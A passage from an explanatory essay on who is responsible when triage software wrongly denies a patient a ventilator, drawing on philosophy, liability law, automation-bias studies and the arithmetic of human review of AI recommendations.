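This is convincing as far as blame goes. Patients sometimes die after surgery in which nobody made an error, and we don't usually say that medicine has a responsibility gap. If all four parties in Ruth's case had behaved reasonably, her family would have suffered a terrible misfortune with no one to blame. Yet they would still need an explanation, and perhaps money, and Tigard's argument doesn't supply either. Tigard also thinks blame is about more than what people deserve. In a passage that *Find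 the Gap* quotes, he says we often hold people to account because we want them to learn from their mistakes.

Other philosophers think we can usually trace the harm to people. Sven Nyholm, whose work Danaher describes, compares a machine to a subordinate. A supervisor can be responsible for what her staff do without controlling every movement, and the same could be true of a hospital that supervises software. Others use the example of trained animals, whose owners are responsible for them even though they can't program them.

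Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to build systems for "meaningful human control", which has two parts, usually called tracking and tracing. A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour responds to the considerations that people think should matter. Its actions trace back to a person if at least one human involved understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it. Ruth's software fails both tests. It treated her arrival by transfer as a reason to refuse her, which no doctor would accept, and nobody understood the system well enough to notice. The people who decided to run it in that condition can answer for that decision.

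Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that the trouble with AI is that many people are responsible for the harm at once, which is the opposite of a gap. That fits Ruth's case better than Matthias's account does. The developer could have asked hospitals about changes in their patients, the managers could have asked what the software used, and the ministry could have required monitoring. Each failure was small. But a family that has to prove its case against three organisations, each with a partial excuse and a lawyer, may end up no better off than if nobody were responsible.

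### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Most writers on this subject want to close responsibility gaps or to show that they don't exist. Danaher argues that some are welcome, and triage is one of his main examples.

He begins with tragic choices, which are choices between moral claims that nobody can meet in full, so every option results in a wrong or a loss. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old, but not both, faces one. Some philosophers reply that the doctor has no duty to do the impossible, so saving one patient wrongs nobody. Others would add up the years of healthy life at stake and choose the option with the larger total.

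Danaher rejects both replies, following Bernard Williams and Lisa Tessman. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If you choose a holiday in Aruba over a summer in New York, you may still wish you had gone to New York, whereas your belief that you got married on a Friday disappears once the calendar shows that it was a Saturday. Similarly, the doctor who saves one patient still feels that she failed the other. Danaher gives two reasons why this may be more than a feeling. Values such as freedom and well-being don't share a common scale, and each person is unique, so helping one doesn't fulfill a duty to another. Even someone who doubts these claims may be unsure enough to keep wondering whether she chose rightly.

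Danaher says people cope with tragic choices in three ways. Under illusionism, they persuade themselves that the choice was easy, which spares them distress but hides the truth. Under delegation, they pass the choice to someone else, who may be better placed to make it but then has to live with it. He cites Facebook's content moderators, who look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. Under responsibilisation, they make the choice and accept responsibility for it. This develops moral character but can also lead to crushing guilt and to unfair blame from people who would have chosen differently.

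Machines change the balance because they can make the choice without suffering. Society would get the benefits of delegation without a triage officer suffering afterwards. But that works only if people accept that no person was responsible for the choice. If the hospital then looks for someone to blame, the officer bears the burden again. Danaher therefore concludes that we should let machines make some tragic choices and accept that no one is responsible for them.

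He limits the claim to tragic choices where people have good reason to trust the system and to think that it deals with the moral trade-offs. People who delegate too much may also lose the ability to make hard choices themselves.

### How heavy is the price for clinicians?

The evidence doesn't show how much of the staff's distress comes from choosing between patients. *Mental health of staff working in intensive care during COVID-19* (Greenberg, Weston and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 709 staff in England in the summer of 2020. About 40% had symptoms that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder. English hospitals never adopted formal ventilator triage, so most of these symptoms presumably had other causes, such as the number of deaths and the fear of infection.

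The philosopher Andrew Jameton used the term "moral distress" in the 1980s for what nurses feel when they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it nearly impossible. In a 2021 survey by the British Medical Association, more than three-quarters of about 1,900 doctors recognised it in their own work, and many blamed a lack of staff. Doctors chose whether to respond, so the survey probably overstates how common it is.

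If moral distress comes mainly from being unable to give proper care, letting a machine choose between patients won't remove much of it. The nurse beside Ruth's bed would still watch her die because there was no ventilator for her. The Italian nurse who remembered a man dying fully conscious under a breathing helmet described the same kind of experience, whoever had made the decision. Delegating the decision would mostly help the triage officer, and hospitals can also help her by sharing the work among a team or giving her a clear rule to follow. Danaher's premise is plausible, but the benefit may be smaller than his argument suggests.

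### Was Ruth's death the result of a tragic choice?

Danaher's argument applies to only part of Ruth's case. Choosing between two people who both need a ventilator is tragic. But estimating Ruth's chances at 45% when the evidence supported 70% was an error, not a choice between values, and someone could have found the correct answer.

If the estimates had been right and Daniel had still come first, Danaher would have a good case for sparing the triage officer any guilt about Ruth. But he gives no reason to excuse the developer, the hospital or the ministry from responsibility for the transfer penalty. He requires the system to be reliable, which implies that somebody has to check it.

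Danaher answers four objections, and some of his answers suggest further limits. One objection is that a lottery would also spare people the burden, without sophisticated software. Danaher agrees that lotteries are often suitable, but replies that computers can help run large ones and that sometimes we want a choice based on reasons, such as when a government divides money among hospitals and must weigh many factors. But he describes the moral claims in triage as finely balanced, which is where he thinks a lottery works best. His reply therefore supports using machines to fund hospitals better than it supports using them to choose between Ruth and Daniel. Someone might still have reason to prefer software to a lottery in order to save more lives, but that reason is unrelated to sparing staff distress.

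Another objection comes from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who says that people who delegate a decision keep all their responsibility for it. If a hospital's managers divided a budget between treatments themselves, they would be responsible for the result. Di Nucci asks why giving the job to a machine should change that.

Danaher replies that delegating a choice is different from making it. Two farmers who can't agree how to divide a field may sensibly go to an arbitrator, and they aren't to blame for where she draws the line. He adds that people who understand how hard tragic choices are should be slow to blame those who delegate them, and that perhaps nobody should have been responsible for the outcome at all. But the farmers' arbitrator can explain her ruling and answer for it, so responsibility moves to her. When a hospital delegates to software, nobody can take on that responsibility.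 Di Nucci is more persuasive about errors like the one that killed Ruth, and Danaher about the regret that follows a sound decision.

A third worry is agency laundering, in which people hide their responsibility for an outcome by handing the decision to something else. Rubel, Castro and Pham, who developed the idea, cite Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target antisemitic groups. The company pointed to the system's complexity, although it controlled the system and made money from the advertisements. Stanford's managers did something similar when they blamed an algorithm for the vaccine list that their own committee's rules had produced.

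Danaher says that responsibility can't be laundered where nobody ought to be responsible. He also accepts that dishonest organisations could call a choice tragic to escape blame. He wants them to decide openly, before delegating a choice, whether it really is tragic and whether the benefit of delegating outweighs the loss of human agency. That would help, provided outsiders take part. A hospital that ran short of ventilators because it had refused to buy any would have every reason to call the resulting choices tragic.

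The last objection is that machines can make the burden heavier, because programmers have to spell out trade-offs that human decision-makers leave vague. COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, started a long argument about fairness. Researchers showed that several reasonable definitions of fairness can't all hold at once. Danaher concedes the point but says that designers can also build systems that don't reveal how they weigh trade-offs, and he thinks this opacity can sometimes be an advantage.

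In triage, that would do too much harm. An opaque system might have spared the managers an uncomfortable discussion about whose life counts for more, but it would also have made the transfer penalty harder to find. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor who reviewed Danaher's paper for Jotwell in 2022, admired the argument but expected to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps.

### The triage officer as crumple zone

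Some attempts to close a gap in responsibility put the blame on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame and so protect the company that designed the system and the organisation that runs it.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been watching a television programme on her phone, but they also criticised Uber, which had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours.

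Ruth's triage officer is in a worse position, because she did nothing careless. Her name is in the record, and the ten-minute window makes it look as though she approved the decision, so it is easy to ask why she didn't stop it. Whether officers in her position can catch such errors is an empirical question, but she had no information that pointed to this one. If the hospital disciplined her, it could say it had dealt with the problem while the transfer penalty went on affecting other patients.

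*Owning Decisions*, a paper about AI that advises people, separates accountability, which requires knowledge and control, from attributability, which concerns whether an action expresses the person who did it. When the officer let the ten minutes pass, her inaction hardly expressed any judgement about Ruth. If she had overridden the software to help a friend, she would clearly bear both kinds of responsibility.

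### How a family can end up with nobody to sue

People can be morally responsible for a decision without being legally liable for it, and in an emergency governments often arrange this deliberately. In April 2020, New York passed the Emergency or Disaster Treatment Protection Act. As *No protocol and no liability* explains, it protected doctors, administrators and hospital managers from civil and criminal liability for harm resulting from the Covid-19 crisis. The immunity had the usual exceptions, including gross negligence and intentional harm. But decisions resulting from a shortage of staff or resources did not count under those exceptions, so the act protected almost any decision about who got a ventilator.

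There were good reasons to give doctors some legal protection. They were risking their lives, and the threat of lawsuits might have led them to keep ventilators on patients who could no longer benefit. But earlier proposals for emergency immunity had not covered some acts, such as removing a ventilator from one patient to help another. The state also said it had no triage protocol, although it had guidelines from 2015. So hospitals had no rule they were required to follow, and patients had no way to sue afterwards. New York repealed the act in 2021.

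Once the health secretary issues a declaration, the federal Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 shields people who make, distribute, plan the use of or administer emergency drugs and devices from liability, except for wilful misconduct. In December 2020, the health department said this protection could cover withholding a scarce product from one person to give it to another. Triage software might also qualify as a protected device, depending on how regulators had classified it.

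Suppose Ruth had died in New York in April 2020. The state act would have protected the triage officer and the hospital. The federal act might have protected them too, along with the developer. American law generally shields governments from lawsuits over policy choices such as which software to approve, so her family might have had nobody to sue. The federal compensation fund for emergency products would probably not have paid them, because it covers injuries caused by using a product, and Ruth died because she didn't get one.

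The family might have had the same problem if a committee had made the decision. Automation makes it worse because the remaining exceptions to immunity depend largely on what a person knew or intended. A doctor who refused Ruth a ventilator because he disliked rural patients might have lost his immunity, since the harm was intentional. Software can rank rural patients last without anyone intending it, so the family may have no misconduct to prove.

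European law is moving the other way on products. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. When judging whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale, the feature that worried Matthias.

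Ruth's family would have a reasonable claim against the developer under these rules, because the software made the same error about many transferred patients. A single wrong forecast would be harder to challenge. If a model gives a hundred patients a 45% chance of survival and 45 of them survive, it is working properly, even though each survivor did better than the forecast. The developer might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. The directive allows this defence unless a country removes it.

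The directive doesn't cover the hospital's decision to use the software or the ministry's decision to approve it. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault in such cases, including against organisations that use AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A claim against the hospital therefore depends on national law, which differs from country to country.

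Causation is difficult to prove everywhere. Many courts ask whether the patient would more likely than not have survived without the error. Ruth's corrected estimate of 70% passes that test. But suppose the correct figures had been 45% for her and 30% for Daniel, and the software had wrongly put her at 25%. She should have had the ventilator, but she would probably have died even with it, so the court would award her family nothing. Some American states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival, which suits triage better because many patients in a severe shortage have less than a 50% chance of surviving.

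### Funds, logs and a named person

A no-fault fund could pay families without requiring them to identify who was at fault. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance, and Danaher recommends greater use of social insurance funds. Such a fund would still have to decide who qualifies. In the earlier example of 100 patients and 50 ventilators, the better model saved 37 of the 50 people who could survive. The other 13 were among the 50 patients refused a ventilator, but nobody can identify them.

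The fund could pay every refused patient's family about a quarter of a full award, which would cost roughly the same as paying 13 families in full. It could then pay the rest of the award when an audit shows that a mistake changed the decision, as in Ruth's case. This would be quicker and fairer than litigation. But a fund supported only by taxpayers gives the developer no reason to improve the software. Charging suppliers more when audits find more errors would restore some of that incentive.

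Families who receive money still won't know how the decision was made, so hospitals also need decision logs. For each decision, the log should record the patient's data, the version of the model, the estimates for everyone competing for the ventilator, the rule, and what the officer saw and did. Logs are essential when a system retrains every night, because unless the hospital keeps the version that ran on the night Ruth died, nobody can reproduce her result or test what would have happened without the transfer penalty. Logs are cheap compared with a ventilator, and they would close most of the accountability gap if families and independent investigators could use them, not only the hospital's lawyers.

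A named responsible officer would deal with the obligation gap. This should be a senior executive at the hospital or regional health authority, with the power to switch the system off and the staff to check its predictions against outcomes. British banks have worked in a similar way since 2016, when regulators began requiring a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. The officer would be responsible for finding out whether the forecasts were going wrong, rather than for every forecast. That is within her control, which answers the objection Matthias would raise, that nobody can fairly be responsible for behaviour they can't predict.

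Giving someone that title without the power or the staff would only mean that a more senior person took the blame for failures she couldn't control. The ministry would also have to decide before the emergency what she must check and how often, and the developer would have to tell her which facts the software uses. With weekly checks, she might have found the transfer penalty before Ruth arrived.

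Legislators could make immunity conditional on these duties. Triage officers who follow the official rules in good faith should have it, because otherwise they could be punished for doing a dreadful job that the state asked them to do. Hospitals and suppliers could receive it only if they keep logs, monitor the system and pay into the fund. Most of this work would have to be finished before an emergency began, which weakens the objection that there is no time for paperwork during one.

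## Does it help to keep a human in charge?

The usual compromise is for the software to recommend and a person to decide. Ruth's hospital had a weak version of this. Its triage officer had ten minutes to object, and she let a wrong decision stand because nothing on her screen suggested a mistake. With more time and information, she might have caught it. But reviewers also overturn decisions that were right, so a hospital needs to know whether they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

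### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) describes how the European Commission proposes to interpret the list. Under this reading, a system that only ranks emergency department patients, without assessing them clinically, would still be high-risk. Having a clinician review the results wouldn't change that, because human oversight is one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

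Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it in any particular case and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when they should question it. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for triage.

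These duties don't apply yet, and they still wouldn't in a pandemic this winter. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). For AI that is part of a regulated product, it is 2 August 2028. Some triage software is also a medical device, so it may have to meet both sets of rules.

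A program that only applied the SOFA colour groups might not fall under the Act, which isn't meant to cover software that runs entirely on rules people wrote. Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits solely automated decisions, would still apply because it covers any kind of software.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signed off on it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes European guidance that human involvement must be more than "just a token gesture". The British regulator says a decision can still be solely automated if a person only rubber-stamped it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency was itself making automated decisions by calculating scores, if lenders drew strongly on them. By that reasoning, a triage system could count as the decision-maker if staff nearly always followed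 its estimates. The system that refused Ruth could count too, since nobody weighed her case.

In its 2021 guidance, the World Health Organization (WHO) takes the broader position that humans should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. It had held its first meeting on AI ethics in 2017, according to *Global health and big data* (Goodman, Litewka and colleagues, 2023). The guidance isn't binding, and hospitals could follow it in very different ways. One hospital might have a doctor approve every refusal, while another might rely on a ministry that writes the rule and can switch the software off.

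### What doctors do with wrong advice

One of the most direct recent tests, registered as *Trust or Verify*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

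*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who received sound AI advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

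Those averages cover all six patients. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients with sound advice, the flawed advice lowered the average on the other three by about 28 points. The trial can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI, because both groups had it.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A triage officer could become just as trusting after a week of good recommendations.

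Explanations don't reliably stop a biased AI from misleading clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the system showed them visually what it had relied on.

Other results are more reassuring. In a trial of AI for reading lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the software was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists did worse with it than without it in only 32 readings, and they improved more often than that. But because the software made so few errors, it had few chances to mislead them. The pathologists could also examine the tissue themselves, whereas a triage officer can't check in advance whether a patient will survive.

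*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot prepared patient reports for specialists. The researchers couldn't tell which notes were written by doctors who had received these reports, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the reports. They may have been careful, or the chatbot may have hardly affected their decisions.

None of these doctors had to refuse anyone a ventilator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that earlier findings are mixed on whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, so it is unclear whether doctors would follow AI advice more often in a surge, when they have less time to check it.

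### Are a doctor and an AI better together?

Even if a doctor sometimes follows bad advice from the software, the two could still do better together if each caught the other's mistakes. In the trials so far, software has usually improved doctors' performance more than doctors' input has improved the software's.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 doctors in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Doctors who could use GPT-4 showed no statistically significant improvement in reasoning over doctors with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than those doctors with only their usual resources. Presumably, many of the doctors with access to GPT-4 saw a good answer and didn't use it.

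*AI Consilium* summarises later trials with more favourable results for combining doctors with AI. In a second trial by Goh's team, doctors with GPT-4 made better treatment decisions than doctors without it, but they took longer and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested having the AI give its opinion before or after the doctor. In both cases, doctors did better than with the usual resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

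Written cases give the software an advantage, because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded what matters. A doctor at the bedside can notice that a patient scored badly for speech because she has never been able to speak. A reviewer who has information the software lacks can be useful even if she doesn't forecast better than it does.

Under New York's guidelines, the triage officer never meets the patients. If software made the recommendation, she would have almost nothing to check it against except the data the software had already used.

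### When review adds mistakes

Suppose a triage system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. A decision is wrong if the ventilator goes to a different patient from the one the rule would have chosen with sound estimates. A reviewer checks all 1,000 decisions, correcting 40% of the errors, about what the most experienced radiologists managed, and overturning 10% of the correct decisions.

She fixes 20 of the 50 errors, leaving 30, but she also overturns 95 of the 950 correct decisions. That makes 125 wrong decisions, so her review has raised the error rate from 5% to 12.5%. She agrees with nine out of ten correct decisions, so she isn't a bad reviewer, but correct decisions outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, which gives her many more chances to add errors than to fix them.

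Call the system's error rate e, the share of errors she corrects c, and the share of correct decisions she overturns f. The error rate after review is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Human review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong decisions than the number of right ones she overturns. If an AI system gets 5% of decisions wrong, a reviewer who corrects 40% of those errors has to overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct decisions to reduce errors overall. Even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than she removed if she overturned more than about 5.3% of the correct decisions.

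Her overrides reduce the total number of errors only if more than half of them are right, because each correct override removes an error and each wrong one adds one. In the example, 20 of the 115 overrides are right, or 17%.

The same reviewer does better when the system is worse:

| System's error rate | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
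| 20% | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| 30% | 18% | 7% | 25% |

The reviewer makes no net difference when the system errs in 20% of cases, and helps when it errs more often. This is a good argument for human review early in a pandemic, when a new disease may have made the forecasts unreliable, although nobody knows the error rate at that stage.

Counting errors can be unfair to her, though, because some do more harm than others. Suppose that in the errors she corrects, the system passed over a patient with an 80% chance of survival for one with a 40% chance. Each correction saves 0.4 lives on average. Her own mistakes mostly swap patients whose chances are nearly equal, and each loses 0.05 lives on average. She then saves eight lives and loses 4.75, so her review saves about three lives per 1,000 decisions while more than doubling the error rate. At these survival odds, her overrides break even if one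 in nine is right.

On the other hand, a reviewer may be most tempted to step in for a patient who moves her and has little chance of surviving. So a hospital needs to find out which decisions its reviewers change, as well as how many.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that staff can use their own discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that research supports none of these approaches, because people are poor at telling good predictions from bad ones, and explanations and training don't fix this. Agencies also usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff they ask to check its predictions.

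The more troubling part of the argument is that requiring human oversight can be worse than having no such rule. Officials who doubt that an algorithm is accurate or fair might otherwise reject it, but they feel able to approve it if the law promises that a person will check every result. A rule meant to protect people can therefore help bring a faulty system into use. The check then catches few errors, and when somebody is harmed, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to be checking, as in the moral crumple zone.

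Green's example from Detroit follows this pattern. Police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and said the technology hadn't failed, although he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it can't change any sentence, and if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't make the score more accurate.

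Much of this evidence comes from courts and police forces, and it may not carry over to hospitals. Whether a judge was wrong to detain someone against an algorithm's advice depends partly on how the judge weighs liberty against public safety. Green also cites child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who did catch many errors in an algorithm's scores. They knew what the caller had reported about the family, so they could check the score against that information.

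The AI Act is better than most of the policies in the survey because it names automation bias and requires hospitals to choose overseers with suitable competence and authority. But it doesn't expressly require anyone to show that the overseers catch mistakes. A hospital could give a trained doctor an override button, meet many of the law's requirements, and still make more errors than the software would alone.

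Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, show by experiment that the planned oversight works, and get democratic approval before they start using it. Under his scheme, a well-tested algorithm can handle most of a decision that needs little discretion, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. Decisions that involve weighing conflicting goals should stay mainly with people. In triage, that would mean leaving the survival forecasts largely to software, if it has been shown to work, and having people choose between saving lives and saving life-years.

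### Four ways to use people in a surge

"A person decides" can describe many arrangements. *Who Does What* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviews 113 papers and identifies 17 ways of dividing the work between people and LLMs. It also tests different arrangements on real diagnostic cases and finds that the choice of arrangement can change the model's answers. For triage, a hospital has four main options.

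A hospital could have a doctor approve every decision, send only doubtful cases to a doctor, or let the software's decisions stand unless someone appeals to a triage committee. It could also leave individual cases to the software, while people write the rule, monitor the results and keep the power to stop the system.

A hypothetical region makes 600 triage decisions a day, including reassessments. Approving a case takes nine minutes, about as long as doctors with GPT-4 spent on each patient in the trial by Goh and colleagues. The software flags 10% of cases, which are harder and take 15 minutes each. Families or doctors appeal in 5% of cases, and three people spend half an hour on each appeal, which is the time limit in California. Three other people each spend eight hours a day monitoring the rule. Apart from the nine minutes and the half hour, these numbers are invented.

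| Design | Staff hours a day | Staff hours if cases double |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every case | 90 | 180 |
| A doctor reviews flagged cases | 15 | 30 |
| A committee hears appeals | 45 | 90 |
| People control the rule only | 24 | 24 |

**Approving every case** takes about 11 full shifts a day from experienced doctors, whom patients also need. The region could cut the time to one minute per case, but then reviewers would approve cases without really checking them. A single hospital system could manage more easily, since it had 29 ventilators to ration on the worst day of the simulated New York crisis, and one reviewer could check those cases in a little over four hours. Reviewers might do better if they had to record their own choice before seeing the software's, which Green considers promising, but then the software would save them no time. Approval makes most sense before staff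 withdraw a ventilator, because the doctor who examines the patient may learn something that isn't in the record.

**Reviewing flagged cases** takes the least time, and it can reduce errors even with a reviewer who would add them by checking every decision. Suppose the software flags 100 of the 1,000 decisions in the earlier example, including 30 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer corrects 12 of those errors and overturns 7 of the 70 correct decisions. Total errors fall from 50 to 45, whereas reviewing every decision raised them to 125.

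Human review depends on flagging the right cases. Ruth's estimate was close to Daniel's, so a rule that flagged near-ties would have caught her case. But the reviewer would still have seen only two percentages. A more useful flag would have shown that her estimate rose from 45% to 70% when the software ignored her transfer.

Another approach is to have other models check the first model's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT generally was, and saw a traffic-light signal for each case based on ratings from three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The method would fail if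 all the models made the same mistake, which is plausible for a disease that wasn't in their training data.

Flags can also make people less careful about cases that aren't flagged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of automated systems in fields such as aviation overlook problems the system doesn't flag. One study cited in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that letting an AI sometimes withhold its advice reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led to more missed cases. The hospital would need to check a random sample of unflagged decisions to find out what it was missing.

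**Hearing appeals** takes more staff than reviewing flagged cases, because several people have to hear each one and be available at night. Almost every refused patient has a reason to appeal, so the 5% in the example could easily become 50%, which would take 450 hours a day. Limiting appeals to factual mistakes, as California does, would reduce the number. It would also make the committee's overrides more likely to be right, since members would be correcting a kidney result or a missing diagnosis instead of guessing at a better forecast. The ventilator has to stay unassigned until the appeal is decided, or the committee may have to take it away from another patient.

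**Controlling only the rule** is the one design that doesn't require more human work as the number of patients grows. It could have caught the mistake about transfers, which was visible only across hundreds of outcomes. Its weakness is that nobody would notice a wrong entry in a single patient's record. It would also be hard to use in Europe. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that someone be able to override the system in a particular case, and under the GDPR a government would probably have to pass a law allowing fully automated triage, with safeguards for patients.

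A region could combine the last three designs and use less staff time than it would by approving every case. In the example, flagged reviews, appeals and monitoring together take 84 hours on an ordinary day of the crisis, compared with 90 for approving every case. If cases double, they take 144 hours, compared with 180. But if half of the cases led to appeals, the combination would take several times as many hours as approving every case. The better reason to combine the designs is that each uses people where they have information the software lacks.

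Hospitals can test their reviewers before an emergency, much as Qazi's team did. A hospital could take 200 past cases, plant errors in 20 of them, and ask its triage officers to review them all at the pace of a surge. It could then count how many overrides were right and estimate the harm the wrong ones would have done. Officers who know it is a drill will probably check more carefully than they would when tired in a real emergency. If their overrides still cause more harm than they prevent, the hospital should return them to patient care.

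## Can public consent make such decisions legitimate?

Testing can measure how often a hospital's software and reviewers make mistakes, but it can't give the hospital authority over people who never agreed to its triage rule. Democracies usually seek that authority through public consent, where the people subject to a rule authorise it, for example by voting or deliberating together. Some philosophers think it is enough that they would have agreed under fair conditions.

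### Why a patient's own consent isn't enough

In ordinary medicine, a doctor's authority to treat a patient comes from the patient. She gives informed consent when she understands a treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and freely permits the doctor to go ahead. Requiring her consent protects her from having things done to her body without her permission.

A patient denied a ventilator she needs is in the opposite position, because she wants the treatment. Ruth, the invented patient who died after software gave the last ventilator to Daniel, never agreed to that decision, and asking her would have made little sense. If the hospital had needed agreement from whichever patient went without, Ruth and Daniel could each have blocked the other, and the ventilator would have gone unused while both died.

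If a hospital asked everyone to sign a form on admission accepting its triage rules, the signatures would be weak evidence of what patients think of the rules, because someone who can't breathe and has nowhere else to go will sign almost anything.

Individual consent still matters for people who don't want a ventilator, and their choice may free one for somebody else. But a shortage, or even the fear of one, gives other people a reason to press for that choice. *Vent*, Mills's study of New York's ventilator rules, describes cases at the start of the pandemic in which group homes in Oregon came under pressure to complete do-not-resuscitate orders for their residents, although the state's hospitals weren't yet short of beds or equipment.

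If consent is to authorise triage, then, people have to give it to the rule, before anyone knows exactly who will lose by it.

### Agreement behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls used a form of hypothetical consent. He asked what people would accept from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows whether they are young or old, healthy or ill, so nobody can tilt a rule in their own favour.

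Suppose 1,000 people in an epidemic each need a ventilator to survive, but only 500 are available. On a ventilator, 900 of them would have a 70% chance of survival and the other 100 would have a 40% chance.

If the hospitals treat the patients with the best chances first, all 500 ventilators go to the larger group, which draws lots for them, and 350 people survive. Someone who could turn out to be any of the 1,000 patients therefore has a 35% chance of living. A lottery among everyone gives about 450 ventilators to the larger group and 50 to the smaller one. That saves 315 people in the larger group and 20 in the smaller, so the same person's chance of living is 33.5%.

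| Rule | Survival in the group of 900 | Survival in the group of 100 | Survival behind the veil | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best chances first | 38.9% | 0% | 35.0% | 350 |
| Lottery | 35.0% | 20.0% | 33.5% | 335 |
| Equal chance of survival for all | 32.6% | 32.6% | 32.6% | 326 |

Anyone behind a veil of ignorance who only wants to survive should choose to treat patients with the best chance of survival first. The economist John Harsanyi defended this way of reasoning, in which people assume they are equally likely to be anyone. It is a good argument that a rule of saving the most lives can be impartial, since each person's survival counts equally in the choice.

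Rawls didn't let people behind the veil use such odds. He thought they would protect themselves against ending up in the worst position, which is hopeless under "best chances first". If they wanted to make the worst chance as good as possible, they would choose the rule in the last row, which equalises survival. Hospitals would then have to ventilate about 81 of the 100 patients who benefit least and only 419 of the other 900, and 24 more people would die than under the first rule. Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions and might not have wanted his argument applied to ventilators. But the veil alone doesn't determine which rule people would choose.

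In two online studies conducted during the pandemic and published in 2021, Karen Huang and colleagues told about 1,700 participants in all about a younger and an older patient who needed the same ventilator. Older participants on the whole opposed favouring the younger patient, but supported it when they imagined not knowing which of the two they would be. Imagining this can make people less self-interested, which is useful to a committee writing a rule, but participants still knew afterwards which choice would favour people their age.

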